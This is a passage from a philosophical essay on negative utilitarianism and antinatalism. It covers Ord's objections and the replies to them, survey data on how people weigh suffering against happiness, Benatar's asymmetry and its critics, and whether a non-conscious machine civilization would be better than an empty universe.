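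Gloor accepts that pizza gives most people more pleasure than potatoes, but he points out that this compares the experiences from outside, and that a person absorbed in eating potatoes may need nothing more. He says that experiences such as holding one's newborn child for the first time get much of their power from their place in a person's life, and would lose much of their appeal if they rested on fake memories. That seems true of holding a newborn, but less obviously true of hearing a piece of music or a joke.

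### Ord's case, version by version

Ord calls the strict view "devastatingly callous" because its supporters would not mind if a joyful utopia became the world of muzak and potatoes. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that nobody in that world would suffer, even from disappointment. Ord describes the change as a threat and a loss, so readers naturally picture people who miss what they had. The Center suggests imagining instead that no world exists yet, and that we can create either blissful people or people who are never troubled by anything. Choosing the untroubled people is then less clearly wrong.

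Reframing the choice removes the sense of loss, but a person who thinks joy is good in itself will still want to create the blissful world. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether anything is better than being untroubled. In another article, the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that thought experiments like this often assume from the start that something is better. The disagreement between Ord and the strict view therefore depends on Knutsson's claim about undisturbed experience.

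Ord argues against lexical negative utilitarians that giving up his utopia to prevent one prick from a rose thorn would be worse for everyone, including the person who would have been pricked. The Center replies that the victim is the person at the moment of pain, and that a pleasure at some other moment does nothing for that victim. This position is consistent, but it requires treating the moments of one life rather like separate people. It would mean that nobody can ever make a pain worthwhile for herself by enjoying something later.

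Ord objects to the threshold view with a series of tiny steps from agony down to a pinprick. The Center repeats Knutsson's replies and adds that Ord measures badness with ordinary numbers that add up. A believer in the threshold rejects that way of measuring, so Ord is assuming part of what he needs to prove. Other ways are possible, since lexical total utilitarianism measures lives with pairs of numbers. The Center is right about the logic, but the threshold is still odd, because even with pairs, some small step in the series has to change the first number, unless the boundary is vague.

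Ord thinks his strongest objection is that negative utilitarians favour choices that are worse for everyone. People sprint for the bus to get to the theatre or stay hungry to see the end of a film, and their lives seem to go better for accepting some discomfort for the sake of enjoyment. A negative utilitarian may have to call such trades morally bad even when they affect nobody else. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö raises a similar problem for views that give priority to the badly off. He imagines a patient whose remaining life would contain 100 more units of happiness than of suffering. If giving her suffering extra weight brings the total down to −1, the theory implies that we should not save her, even though her life would be worth living for her.

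Knutsson doubts that the everyday examples involve trading suffering for happiness. Sprinting for a bus may not count as suffering, and exercise prevents a good deal of suffering later. He offers a clearer example of such a trade, in which a person takes money to be ill for a day and spends it on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it is reasonable for some negative utilitarians to call that unwise. His reply answers the gym and bus examples, but not Tännsjö's example of the patient.

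For that case, Knutsson proposes that suffering is worse for the person herself than equally strong happiness is good for her. The Center agrees, and suggests measuring both by how intense they feel. If suffering counts triple in a person's own welfare, the earlier trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness is bad for each person as well as morally bad, so rejecting it no longer leaves everyone worse off.

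The difficulty returns if everyone understands the trade and still wants it, because the theory then implies they are all wrong about their own good. Knutsson accepts that this can happen, at least in hypothetical cases. He adds that every utilitarian sometimes has to overrule people about their own good, unless the theory defines that good as what they want. The Center describes the opposite case, in which everyone refuses to endure intense suffering for a larger amount of pleasure, and a traditional utilitarian has to say they should accept.

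Ord also finds some of the practical implications absurd. He says many negative utilitarians would have to call the death of one's mother "astoundingly good", other things being equal, and say that the best healthcare system is the one that saves the fewest lives. Knutsson answers that her death would only be less bad than her continued suffering, and that for his own mother even "moderately" bad would be a better word than "astoundingly". A negative utilitarian who counts frustrated plans as harms could also think her death is worse. Knutsson also does not see how copying a failed state's healthcare would reduce suffering. These replies make the theory look less monstrous in practice, but anyone who counts only painful experience must still accept Ord's underlying point that a painless death that prevents suffering is, considered alone, an improvement. Ord uses the same reasoning in his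 objection about destroying the world.

Traditional utilitarians face similar versions of many of these objections. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts this in a 2022 draft and looks for new counterexamples that affect only negative utilitarians. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that traditional utilitarians face worse versions of those too.

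Ord's essay is perhaps most useful for explaining why the view attracts people. When Popper contrasts someone in pain with someone who is doing well, the person in pain is also worse off. To separate these features, Ord asks whether you would rather spare a very happy person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the wretched person may care mainly about helping the worst off, which doesn't require being a negative utilitarian. The psychiatrist Brent Kious, in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, also doubts that suffering has special moral significance, at least if suffering means distress at a threat to something one cares about.

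Ord thinks other people are really moved by a belief about population. They prefer relieving someone's pain to creating a new happy person because they see no value in creating happy people. That belief does not require giving suffering more weight within anyone's life. But it matters a great deal to the choice between human survival and a non-conscious civilization, because most of the happiness in a long human future would belong to people who do not exist yet. If their happiness adds nothing and the suffering of the unlucky ones still counts, survival ranks below the non-conscious civilization. Benatar's asymmetry between pleasure and pain, the best-known argument for antinatalism, supports the same ranking.

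### How much happiness do people ask for?

Ord and his critics repeatedly appeal to what seems obvious, so it helps to know what other people find obvious. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total.

In one experiment, researchers analysed answers from 474 Americans in two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, this group said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group imagined people who each had both kinds of experience, and said on average that these people would have to be happy 75% of the time. Participants may have given these answers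 because they think torture is more intense than falling in love, so the 3:1 ratio does not show that they count suffering triple.

The researchers then gave 356 participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, and varied how strongly the people in the imaginary world felt happiness or suffering.

| Happiness | Suffering | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
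|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 |

Participants asked for more happy people when the suffering was extreme, but their answers changed surprisingly little. On the scale, mild happiness was +1 and extreme suffering was −100. A traditional utilitarian who took those numbers literally would accept a world with mild happiness and extreme suffering only if just over 99% of people were happy, and the average answer was 82%. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, the same utilitarian would require about 1% to be happy, and the average answer was 62%. If we treated the answers as exact weights, people would be giving suffering less than a twentieth of the weight of happiness in the first case and about 160 times its weight in the second. They were probably thinking more about how many people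 were happy than about how much happiness and suffering there was.

In a third experiment, with 278 people, Caviola and colleagues dealt with intensity more carefully. They described only mild feelings and told participants that the happy and unhappy ones were equally intense, so anyone in the imaginary world who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. On average, participants still wanted about 62% of people to be happy, or 60% of each person's time, which is roughly 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%, which is roughly the traditional utilitarian answer. Many people apparently give suffering no extra weight, and the average is higher because others do.

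Even a modest extra weight on suffering could change the ranking. In the earlier example with 140 units of happiness and 90 of suffering, survival fell below the non-conscious civilization once suffering counted about 1.56 times as much as happiness. The two averages in the third experiment correspond to weights of about 1.6 and 1.5, so only the first would rank survival lower.

Other surveys have produced much more extreme answers. Caviola and colleagues describe a small study in which the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and 13 said that no number of people receiving pleasure would be enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*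 cites Brian Tomasik's survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. It also reports a pilot study by Caviola's team, in which 172 people wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

These answers are closer to a threshold view, but most of them are about pressing a button. A person can think an outcome would be better on balance and still refuse to cause someone pain to achieve it. Tomasik's question avoids this problem because the suffering and the happy years belong to the same person. It may be the best evidence here that many people have something like a threshold.

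Such results may not tell us how much suffering really matters. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* combines the unequal weights that Caviola's team found with the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and gets a negative total for humanity. That calculation treats the average participant's weight as correct, and assumes that a weight from a question about torture and love applies to people rating their own lives. In an online discussion of the research, *The psychology of population ethics*, one commenter used the phrase "500 million Elvis fans can't be wrong" for the general idea of deferring to the public.

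In later experiments, Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred adding new suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable and so raised average welfare. When prompted to reflect, participants cared more about total welfare. First reactions to questions about populations are evidently not very reliable, so a moral theory should not have to match all of them. The surveys are more useful for checking claims about what everyone finds obvious. They suggest that giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness is common. They give much less support to the strict view, since the average participant was willing to accept a world in which a quarter of the people felt as if they were being tortured.

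The result most relevant to human survival, however, is that participants gave happiness about as much weight as suffering when judging whether a new person should exist. The researchers asked 157 people to imagine a million people in a neutral state, then rate the addition of one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding the happy person received an average rating of 5.06, and adding the unhappy person 3.08. These ratings are almost equally far from the midpoint, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant. Participants also rated adding a neutral person as a slight improvement, at 4.23. The researchers had predicted that participants would care more about keeping the unhappy person out, as one might expect of people who wanted three happy lives for every tortured one.

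## Does antinatalism prefer a world without experience?

On average, participants in that last experiment thought that gaining a happy person makes the world better. The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms the new person, even one who is glad to be alive. If he is right, a long human future would harm billions of people, while a civilization without consciousness would harm nobody. But it does not immediately follow that the civilization is the better outcome.

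### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a reply to critics, Benatar compares a scenario in which a person, X, exists with one in which X never exists. He uses pain and pleasure to stand for harms and benefits of every kind.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because nobody misses it |

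Few people would dispute the column in which X exists. The argument depends on the column in which X never exists, where Benatar treats absent pain and absent pleasure differently. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody benefits from it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

Never existing therefore has an advantage in the row for pain, since no pain is better than pain. Existing has no offsetting advantage in the row for pleasure, because although X's pleasures are good for X, nobody would have been worse off without them if X had never existed. Benatar concludes that never existing is better, however much pleasure X would have had.

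When Benatar calls the absence of pain "good", he means that it is better than the pain X would have felt, judged by the interests X would have had. Similarly, when he calls the absence of pleasure "not bad", he means that it is not worse than the pleasure. He considers the absence of pain neutral in itself, so he does not think an empty planet has value because it lacks pain.

Benatar's main reason for accepting the asymmetry is that it explains four other judgements, which he thinks are common:

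- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for the child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- A parent can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child, having failed to create that child.
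- We are sad about suffering people in distant places, but we do not mourn the happy people who are missing from an uninhabited island or planet.

The judgement about uninhabited places is most relevant to the choice of futures, because a planet of unfeeling machines would be uninhabited in this sense.

Benatar suspects that most people accept the asymmetry until they see what it implies. Caviola's survey gives some reason to doubt this, since the participants who favored adding a happy person hadn't been told about antinatalism. Benatar could reply that they were judging the world rather than the new person's interests. He also gives little weight to untrained opinion. When the philosopher David Spurrett objected that people do talk about having children for the children's sake, Benatar answered that people also talk to the dead in eulogies.

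The argument doesn't depend on how much pleasure a life contains, so it applies even to a nearly perfect life. Benatar accepts in his 2006 book that a life of utter bliss with a single pinprick in it is worse than no life. Without the pinprick, the life would be exactly as good as no life. The philosopher Campbell Brown quotes Benatar's statement that a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit", and argues that this view leads to dubious verdicts. If a mildly pleasant life and an ecstatic one, both painless, are each exactly as good for a person as never existing, they ought to be exactly as good as each other, but anyone would rather have the ecstatic one.

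### From a harmed person to a worse world

The asymmetry compares two scenarios from one person's point of view, whereas ranking the four futures means comparing whole outcomes. *Benatar and Beyond* (Draper 2023) quotes Benatar as saying, "I am not making an impersonal evaluation". He is asking whether existence is better or worse for the person, and leaves open whether that person's existence makes the world better. Draper believes that a very happy life does improve the world somewhat. Someone could therefore agree with Benatar that every future person would be better off never existing, and still think human survival is the best of the four outcomes.

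The step from harmed people to a worse outcome requires a further principle, most naturally that an outcome is worse than another if it is worse for somebody and better for nobody. On Benatar's view, survival is worse for everyone who would be born in the human future, because they would all feel some pain and would have missed nothing by never existing. Together with the principle, this makes both the non-conscious civilization and the empty universe better than human survival.

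People who are already alive complicate this reasoning. Benatar thinks they have an interest in continuing to live, and that a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. He gives the example of a person born without a limb. People alive now may also be better off if a next generation cares for them in old age. Human survival would then be better for somebody, and the principle would no longer give an answer. One would have to weigh the benefits to present people against the harm to future people, and Benatar acknowledges that the asymmetry does not show how great that harm is.

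Benatar goes on to judge whole outcomes. He wrote in 2006 that it would be "better if humans (and other species) became extinct", meaning that people would die without being replaced, not that anyone should kill them. He added that, other things being equal, the longer sentient life lasts, the more suffering there will be. He does not mention there the happiness that would also occur, and a later exchange helps explain why.

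The philosopher Skott Brill argued that if pleasure is good in itself, its absence must be worse than its presence. Benatar replied that "pleasure is intrinsically good" can mean either that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. He accepts only the first claim. He illustrates his objection to the second with imaginary creatures called shmersons, who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He finds it bizarre to think that the world is worse because there are no shmersons to enjoy this.

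If Benatar is right about shmersons, nothing of value is missing from a planet of unfeeling machines. But the example is slightly unfair because the pleasure in it is so silly. The absence of anyone who can love another person or understand a proof seems more like a loss, at least to someone who already values those things.

If we add the further principle and leave out present people, Benatar's view ranks the non-conscious civilization and the empty universe as tied for first. Strict negative utilitarians agree, but Benatar's view does not determine whether human survival is better or worse than human extinction in which wildlife survives. His argument applies to any sentient animal, so both outcomes contain harmed beings, and choosing between them requires an estimate of how badly their lives go.

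### Other explanations for the four judgements

Many critics accept some or all of Benatar's four judgements but explain them differently. Elizabeth Harman suggests that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause happiness. This would explain why creating a miserable child is wrong and failing to create a happy one is not. Draper finds this explanation incomplete because it does not explain why we have a much stronger reason to give an existing person several more decades of happy life than to create a new person who would enjoy several happy decades. Benatar can explain the difference, because only the existing person would miss out on those years.

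Rivka Weinberg, who thinks Benatar's conclusion is probably right but rejects his argument for it, points out that only people who exist at some time have interests. If a couple decide not to have a happy child, there is no child whose interests they have set back. Benatar replies that Weinberg considers only what happens when people fail in a supposed duty. Consider two possible children, Sad and Happy:

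| Supposed duty | If the parents fail in it | If the parents fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to create Sad | A real person suffers | Nobody exists to benefit |
| To create Happy | Nobody exists to suffer | A real person benefits |

If we consider only what happens when each duty is broken, Sad's case has a victim and Happy's does not, so only the duty concerning Sad seems real. If we consider only what happens when each duty is fulfilled, Happy's case has a beneficiary and Sad's does not, which would support the opposite conclusion. Weinberg needs a reason to focus on broken duties, and Benatar thinks his asymmetry provides one. Benatar makes the same reply to Gerald Harrison, a fellow antinatalist who holds that a duty exists only if breaking it would wrong somebody.

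This is a good reply, though his asymmetry is not the only possible reason. One could also say that avoiding harm matters more than giving benefits, at least when creating people. Benatar thinks this would lead to antinatalism too, because human lives contain so much harm. But that depends on how much extra weight harm gets. If harm matters twice as much as benefit, it would still be fine to create a person whose life contains ten times as much good as bad.

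David Boonin offers the most elaborate alternative. He imagines a Lucky Child who would experience a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain, and tries to explain why creating this child is acceptable but not obligatory. He proposes that the absence of pleasure is worse than its presence whenever having the pleasure would better serve the possible person's interests, so it would be worse for the Lucky Child never to exist. But he also proposes that an act is normally wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody who actually exists at some time. If the parents decide against having the child, the child never exists, so they do nothing wrong.

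Benatar objects that we cannot apply the idea of better-served interests without already knowing whether existence is good for the Lucky Child, which is the point in dispute. He also objects that a principle about wrong acts can explain only the judgement about duties. On Boonin's view, the absence of happy people is a loss even if nobody acted wrongly, so we have something to regret about an uninhabited planet.

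Boonin could accept this, as Brill does when he suggests that perhaps we should regret that happy people were never created. The disagreement would then be about whether that regret makes sense. Anyone who feels that regret would also have a reason to regret a planet on which machines had replaced everyone who could be happy.

### Accepting the asymmetry but not the conclusion

Ben Bradley, one of the critics Benatar (2012) answers in *Still Better Never to Have Been*, argues that the four cells contradict each other. If calling pleasure good means that it is better than its absence, then the absence must be worse, and Benatar cannot call that absence "not bad". Benatar's answer, as Draper reports it, is that pleasure is better than an absence that deprives somebody, so he can still call an absence that deprives nobody "not bad".

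Draper thinks Benatar is right about all four cells but wrong to conclude that it is better never to exist. On her account, pain is bad unconditionally, but a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. So the standards for comparing existing with never existing depend on which is actual.

Suppose Jane Doe would have an exceptionally good life. If she exists, her pleasure and her pain both count, and by those standards her life is better than never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value but her pain would still have been bad, and by those standards never existing is better. Benatar in effect uses only the standard that applies either way, which is the badness of pain. Draper thinks both sets of standards deserve equal weight. Because they give opposite rankings, she concludes that the two scenarios are incomparable, meaning that neither is better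 and they are not equally good.

Draper gives the standards equal weight because Benatar's method implies that somebody with a very good life would have been better off never existing, which contradicts common sense. Benatar already accepts that implication, so this reason will not persuade him. But Draper does show that someone can accept the four cells without accepting Benatar's conclusion.

If her method also works for whole populations, a human future with much more happiness than suffering would be neither better nor worse than a non-conscious civilization. A human future with more suffering than happiness would be worse by both sets of standards. Antinatalists would then have no more reason than traditional utilitarians to prefer the non-conscious civilization, though they would lack the utilitarian's reason to prefer a happy human future.

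Some people find the conclusion offensive as well as false. Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, compares it to telling somebody they are a waste of space. The comparison captures why people dislike the view, but Benatar thinks that people matter and that existence is bad for them, not that they are in the way.

### How bad are actual lives?

Benatar has a separate argument about the quality of human lives, which he uses both to show how great the harm of existence is and as an independent reason for antinatalism. He begins with evidence that people misjudge how well their lives are going. Most people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and are too optimistic about the future. They get used to misfortunes, so their reported well-being recovers even when their circumstances do not. They also compare themselves with other people, so they overlook the hardships that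 everybody shares.

He then lists bad things that people overlook when they assess their lives, and concludes that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe. He adds that, even if a reader rejects this, every new child could suffer something terrible. He compares having children to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at somebody else.

The philosopher Brooke Trisel doubts the evidence of optimism because psychologists rely heavily on American undergraduates as subjects. Benatar cites researchers who found the same tendency in other groups, including children and mill-workers. Trisel also mentions a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain during the previous year, and points out that the other 78% had not. Benatar replies that 22% seems high to him, and that the chance of suffering persistent pain over a lifetime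 is much higher.

Saul Smilansky defends people's reports about their own lives, arguing that they must reflect something real because people tend to say they are happier in countries where conditions are better. Benatar answers that we should expect the same pattern if everybody exaggerates. People in richer and poorer countries could all rate their lives too highly, and the richer countries would still have higher ratings. He is right that the reports may be too high, and somebody who rates their life at 8 out of 10 might really be at 6. But this does not show that people's lives are worse than neutral.

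Benatar makes this gap harder to close by measuring lives against perfection. Trisel thinks we should use a standard that the laws of nature allow people to reach. Benatar sees nothing wrong with a higher one, and compares it to marking a student's work out of 100 while setting a lower pass mark. Human beings fall far short of perfection, since they get ill and usually die before the age of 100. But whether their lives are better than a world without experience depends on the pass mark. A life that scores 60 out of 100 may still be good for the person living it. Benatar suggests that only a perfect life is worth starting, but he needs the asymmetry to establish this, because the evidence about pain and optimism does not.

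The evidence could still matter to people who reject the asymmetry, since even traditional utilitarians prefer the non-conscious civilization if sentient life is bad on balance. Smilansky considers the rarity of suicide a sign that life is not that bad. Benatar replies that evolution has given people a strong will to live, and that even a person who would have been better off never existing may have good reason not to die. Suicide rates are therefore weak evidence about the quality of life, though they are not evidence that life is bad.

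### Antinatalists who do not rank outcomes

Many antinatalists object to the act of having children, and this objection doesn't require a view about which future is best. The philosopher Matti Häyry and the activist Amanda Sukenick describe several such arguments in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024).

Seana Shiffrin, who is not necessarily an antinatalist herself, argues that creating a person requires consent that nobody can give in advance. We may presume someone's consent to protect them from harm, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, but not merely to benefit them. A child who does not exist yet is in no danger, so parents cannot presume its consent to being born. On this view, having children is wrong, or at least problematic, even if the human future would be wonderful.

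Julio Cabrera starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. He thinks parents violate this principle because they create children for their own purposes and keep manipulating them after birth. Kant held that we must not lie even when telling the truth will lead to terrible harm. Similarly, Cabrera can say that people must not have children even if human extinction would be a misfortune. Someone could therefore accept his argument and consistently rank human survival above the non-conscious civilization.

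Häyry's own argument is that having a child is a risk, because the child might have a miserable life. It is like giving a stranger a bag that contains either jewels or explosives. Critics answer that careful parents can make the risk very small. He and Sukenick reply that children have children of their own, so if a family continues for long enough, one of its members will almost certainly have a terrible life. They compare that person to the child in Omelas and conclude that contributing to such a life is wrong, other things being equal. To conclude that the whole future is worse than nothing, they would also need to hold, as lexical threshold negative utilitarians do, that the happiness of everyone else in the family cannot make up for that life.

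Other antinatalists do have a view about outcomes, and the most important difference between them is what they value.

| Reason for antinatalism | Does it imply a ranking of outcomes? | Position of the non-conscious civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of consent | No | Undetermined |
| Using children as means | No | Undetermined |
| Risk to the child | Not without a rule for weighing one life against others | Undetermined |
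| Benatar's asymmetry | Only with a further principle | Tied for first |
| Only suffering matters | Yes | Tied for first |
| All living things matter | Yes | Below extinction with wildlife |

Antinatalists who value all living things want people to stop having children because humans destroy other species. The theorist Patricia MacCormack hopes that humans will disappear and leave the Earth to other forms of life. On this view, machines that replaced every animal would repeat the worst thing humans did.

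Häyry and Sukenick accept all the standard defences of antinatalism but doubt that these defences persuade anyone else. They call the argument from the poor quality of life unconvincing, the asymmetry incomprehensible and the argument from consent complicated. In an earlier paper, *Imposing a Lifestyle*, they focus on people who already exist and object to how societies pressure them into having children. This objection may be more useful to activists, but it is even less relevant to whether a future without people would be better.

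### Machines that can feel

If suffering makes it wrong to create a child, it should also make it wrong to create a machine that can suffer. Häyry and Sukenick report in *The Philosophy To End All Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2024) that some antinatalists oppose developing machine sentience. They write that in the best possible world nobody would suffer, because the cycle of sentience, "be that organic or otherwise", would be broken.

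In their book, they call this position artificial-intelligence antinatalism. Its supporters worry that engineers could mass-produce billions of suffering machines, which might then build more machines like themselves. Sentience-based antinatalists would have to oppose this for the same reason they oppose human and animal births. The two authors say their own intuitions about artificial life differ slightly.

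Woolfe, in *Digital Antinatalism* (2021), points out that a person can oppose creating sentient AI without opposing human births. People might abuse a program that shows no visible signs of distress, and one developer could create trillions of programs with awful lives. He also says it is unclear how many antinatalists have thought about the subject. Neither of these objections to sentient AI applies to machines that feel nothing. A sentience-based antinatalist could therefore oppose sentient artificial successors as strongly as human births and have no objection to non-sentient ones, even if the two behaved identically.

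### Häyry's map and the successors who feel nothing

In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), Häyry classifies antinatalist positions, partly to locate his own. His main division is between antinatalists who accept human extinction and those who try to avoid it.

Antinatalists who accept extinction disagree about which species should stop reproducing. Those who care only about suffering have reason to include every sentient animal. Others may include only humans, either because they give humans a special moral status, as Cabrera does, or because they value all life.

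Some who want to avoid extinction would allow births when conditions improve, or only to parents who can give a child a good life. Häyry thinks this should be called "selective pronatalism", since it encourages some people to have children. Others hope for medical treatments that would let existing people live for a thousand years or more without having children. He has no decisive objection to this if people may end their lives when they choose, but he expects accidents and violence to kill everyone eventually.

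The remaining option is for humanity to continue in a virtual world. Häyry doubts that people could survive the move, because copying a mind into a computer would probably kill the original person and create a new one who resembled them. An antinatalist would then object, as with any birth, that the new person might suffer.

Häyry supports voluntary human extinction, wants farmers to stop breeding animals, and thinks that virtual human continuity "without sentience" could be acceptable under strict conditions. He admits that this combination is a patchwork. He arrives at it by trying to be kind, which for him includes bringing joy as well as preventing pain, rather than by adding up suffering. He also balances fellow feeling for all sentient beings against respect for the directions that other beings choose for themselves. He therefore does not advocate extinction for wild animals or for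 people who want to continue, although he might press an imaginary button that ended all suffering at once.

In his remark about virtual continuity, he comes close to accepting a non-conscious civilization. But he says only that it could be acceptable, and he has in mind a continuation of humanity, not machines with no connection to human minds. He also considers it highly improbable that anyone could guarantee the absence of sentience or suffering. By the end of the paper, he excludes virtual continuity from antinatalism because it would bring new individuals into existence. That is a good reason to exclude virtual people who can feel, but less clearly a reason to exclude a program that nobody can harm.

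Häyry raises a different difficulty for that case. He asks what the motivation would be for producing virtual lives that had no sentience, and he does not offer one.

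## Is a non-conscious civilization any better than an empty universe?

Häyry's question is hard because a machine that feels nothing gains nothing from existing. Both traditional and negative utilitarians rank a non-conscious civilization and an empty universe equally, since neither contains happiness or suffering.

A non-conscious civilization and an empty universe are very different, but not in anything these theories count. The two are therefore exactly tied, and the smallest difference in suffering would break the tie. If one carried a one-in-a-million chance of a single toothache, a strict negative utilitarian would have to prefer the other. By contrast, when two careers are so different that neither seems better, a slightly higher salary in one usually doesn't settle the choice.

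A non-conscious civilization could be better or worse than an empty universe if it affected whether anyone suffers later, or if something besides experience matters. Knutsson (2017) mentions a possible theory on which beauty has value of its own alongside well-being. Someone who put suffering first and beauty second might prefer the machines if they built cathedrals, but not if they paved over mountains.

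### Life could start again

In 1963 the philosophers H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins published a symposium on the negative utilitarianism that R. N. Smart had derived from Popper. Both rejected the view, as J. J. C. Smart records. Watkins objected that destroying all life would not end pain for good, because "living matter might emerge from the slime once more" and evolution would start over. Anyone who wanted only to minimise pain would have to destroy the possibility of life, which Watkins liked to think was beyond human power.

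Watkins made his point to criticise a theory, but it also bears on the tie. The empty universe scores zero because, by definition, it never contains a sentient being again, whereas a planet that is lifeless today might later produce one. Suppose a lifeless Earth has a 10% chance of producing sentient animals, which would suffer 1,000 units in total. On the strict view, its expected value is −100. If a machine society on the same planet reduced the chance to 1%, the expected value would be −10, so the machines would be worth having even though their own existence adds no value.

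These figures are invented, and the real chance depends on what remains. Häyry and Sukenick point out that surviving plants and bacteria could eventually develop sentience again. Starting from bare rock and water would probably take much longer. Life on Earth began some four billion years ago, and most of that time passed before animals with nervous systems appeared. The planet will not stay habitable forever, so sentience might not have time to evolve again. Knutsson makes the same point about a second civilization, which would take even longer to develop.

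### The antinatalists who have to stay

In *The Paradox of Sentiocentric Antinatalism* (2025), the philosopher Masahiro Morioka works out what sentience-based antinatalists would have to do if they took this possibility seriously. These antinatalists oppose the birth of any creature that can suffer. They believe that pleasure cannot offset even a very small pain, and that caring about human pain while ignoring the pain of other animals would be discriminatory. Morioka follows their project through four phases to understand its logic, and he does not recommend it.

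In the first phase, antinatalists try to end human births by persuasion alone. They are very unlikely to persuade everybody within a lifetime, so they need younger people to continue the work, and those people will be the children of parents who ignored them. Morioka describes three possible responses to this. Antinatalists could blame the parents for the births and see nothing wrong with recruiting the children. They could admit that they are using other people's children as an instrument, and accept this as a small evil in pursuit of their goal. Or they could recruit nobody, make their ideas available, and wait for children to grow up and reach the same conclusion on their own.

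The second phase concerns other animals, which cannot decide to stop breeding. Only people could stop them, so people would have to remain until no sentient animal was left. If the last antinatalists were growing old while the oceans were still full of fish, Morioka thinks they should have children. Those children would suffer, but far less than all the animals that would otherwise keep reproducing.

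Trees, bacteria and other living things that presumably feel nothing would remain. They do no harm by existing, but they could evolve into creatures that suffer, so in the third phase the antinatalists would have to eliminate them and live without forests or flowers. Life could still arise from lifeless matter on Earth or a nearby planet, so the fourth phase never ends. The antinatalists watch for new life, maintain their monitoring equipment, and raise children to take over from them.

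Morioka sums up the paradox facing sentience-based antinatalists: "in order to stop all procreation, they have to keep procreating". He thinks their principle is internally consistent, but that acting on it in a universe where life can evolve defeats its purpose. He concludes that they have a strict duty to survive indefinitely and cannot have one to bring about human extinction. He doesn't think this should make them abandon their view. He compares them to Stoics and ascetics, and imagines them as extremely lonely on their dead planet but happy, because they would know exactly what their lives were for.

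The seriousness of the paradox depends on why a person is an antinatalist. Someone who wants to minimize suffering can consistently accept a few births to prevent many more, much as a parent can accept the pain of a child's vaccination. The paradox is more awkward for antinatalists who object that children cannot consent to being born, or that parents use them for their own purposes. Morioka doesn't discuss the argument from consent, but having a child to guard a dead planet seems as clear a case as any of using a child.

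Even for people who count only suffering, the duty depends on how likely life is to return. Morioka writes that sentient life must not evolve again "at all costs", but the guards would suffer in every generation, and sentient life might never return. Suppose the guards suffer 100 units every million years, and a new era of sentient life would bring 10,000 units. The guards reduce suffering only if they prevent such an era more than once every hundred million years on average. If life arises less often than that, it would be better for the guards to have no children.

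Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, argues that if human existence is bad overall for humans because of some evil it causes, people should end human procreation, provided that they do not generate more of the same evil by doing so. The return of creatures much like humans would probably violate this condition. Whether the return of suffering animals would also violate it depends on which evil is meant.

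### A guardian that feels nothing

Morioka grants that an automatic system run by artificial intelligence might be able to take over the watch. However, the system could suffer a major breakdown, which the antinatalists would have to rush to repair. People would therefore have to remain as a repair crew, and they would still need children to replace them.

Morioka's argument suggests a way out of the paradox, though he does not propose it himself. In his argument, people are needed only because the machines might break down in a way that they cannot repair. A non-conscious civilization acts, plans and builds by definition, so presumably it could also repair itself and build its own replacements. If it were reliable enough, nobody would have to be born to look after it, and the paradox would disappear.

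The machines could be less reliable than a system with a human repair crew and still lead to less expected suffering. Suppose that over some long period the crew suffers 100 units, and that with the crew's help the system has a 1% chance of failing to stop a new era of sentient life containing 10,000 units of suffering. The expected total is 100 + (1% × 10,000) = 200 units. If machines working alone had a 1.5% chance of failing, their expected total would be only 150 units, because nobody suffers while they work. In this example, the machines remain the better choice until their chance of failure reaches 2%.

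So a non-conscious civilization can be better than a lifeless planet that nobody watches, but it is no better than a universe that is certain to stay empty. The machines are valuable only because they can guard against future suffering, and such a universe would have none.

Machines that feel nothing would be good guardians against the return of sentient life only if they aimed to prevent it, and they might have quite different aims. They might build telescopes and ignore slime that could evolve into sentient life, or create animals to study. Bostrom's uninhabited society develops through economic competition, which gives it no particular reason to guard against new life. The machines might also turn out to suffer themselves. A strict negative utilitarian therefore has reason to prefer a machine civilization to an empty universe only if that civilization would keep sentient life from returning.

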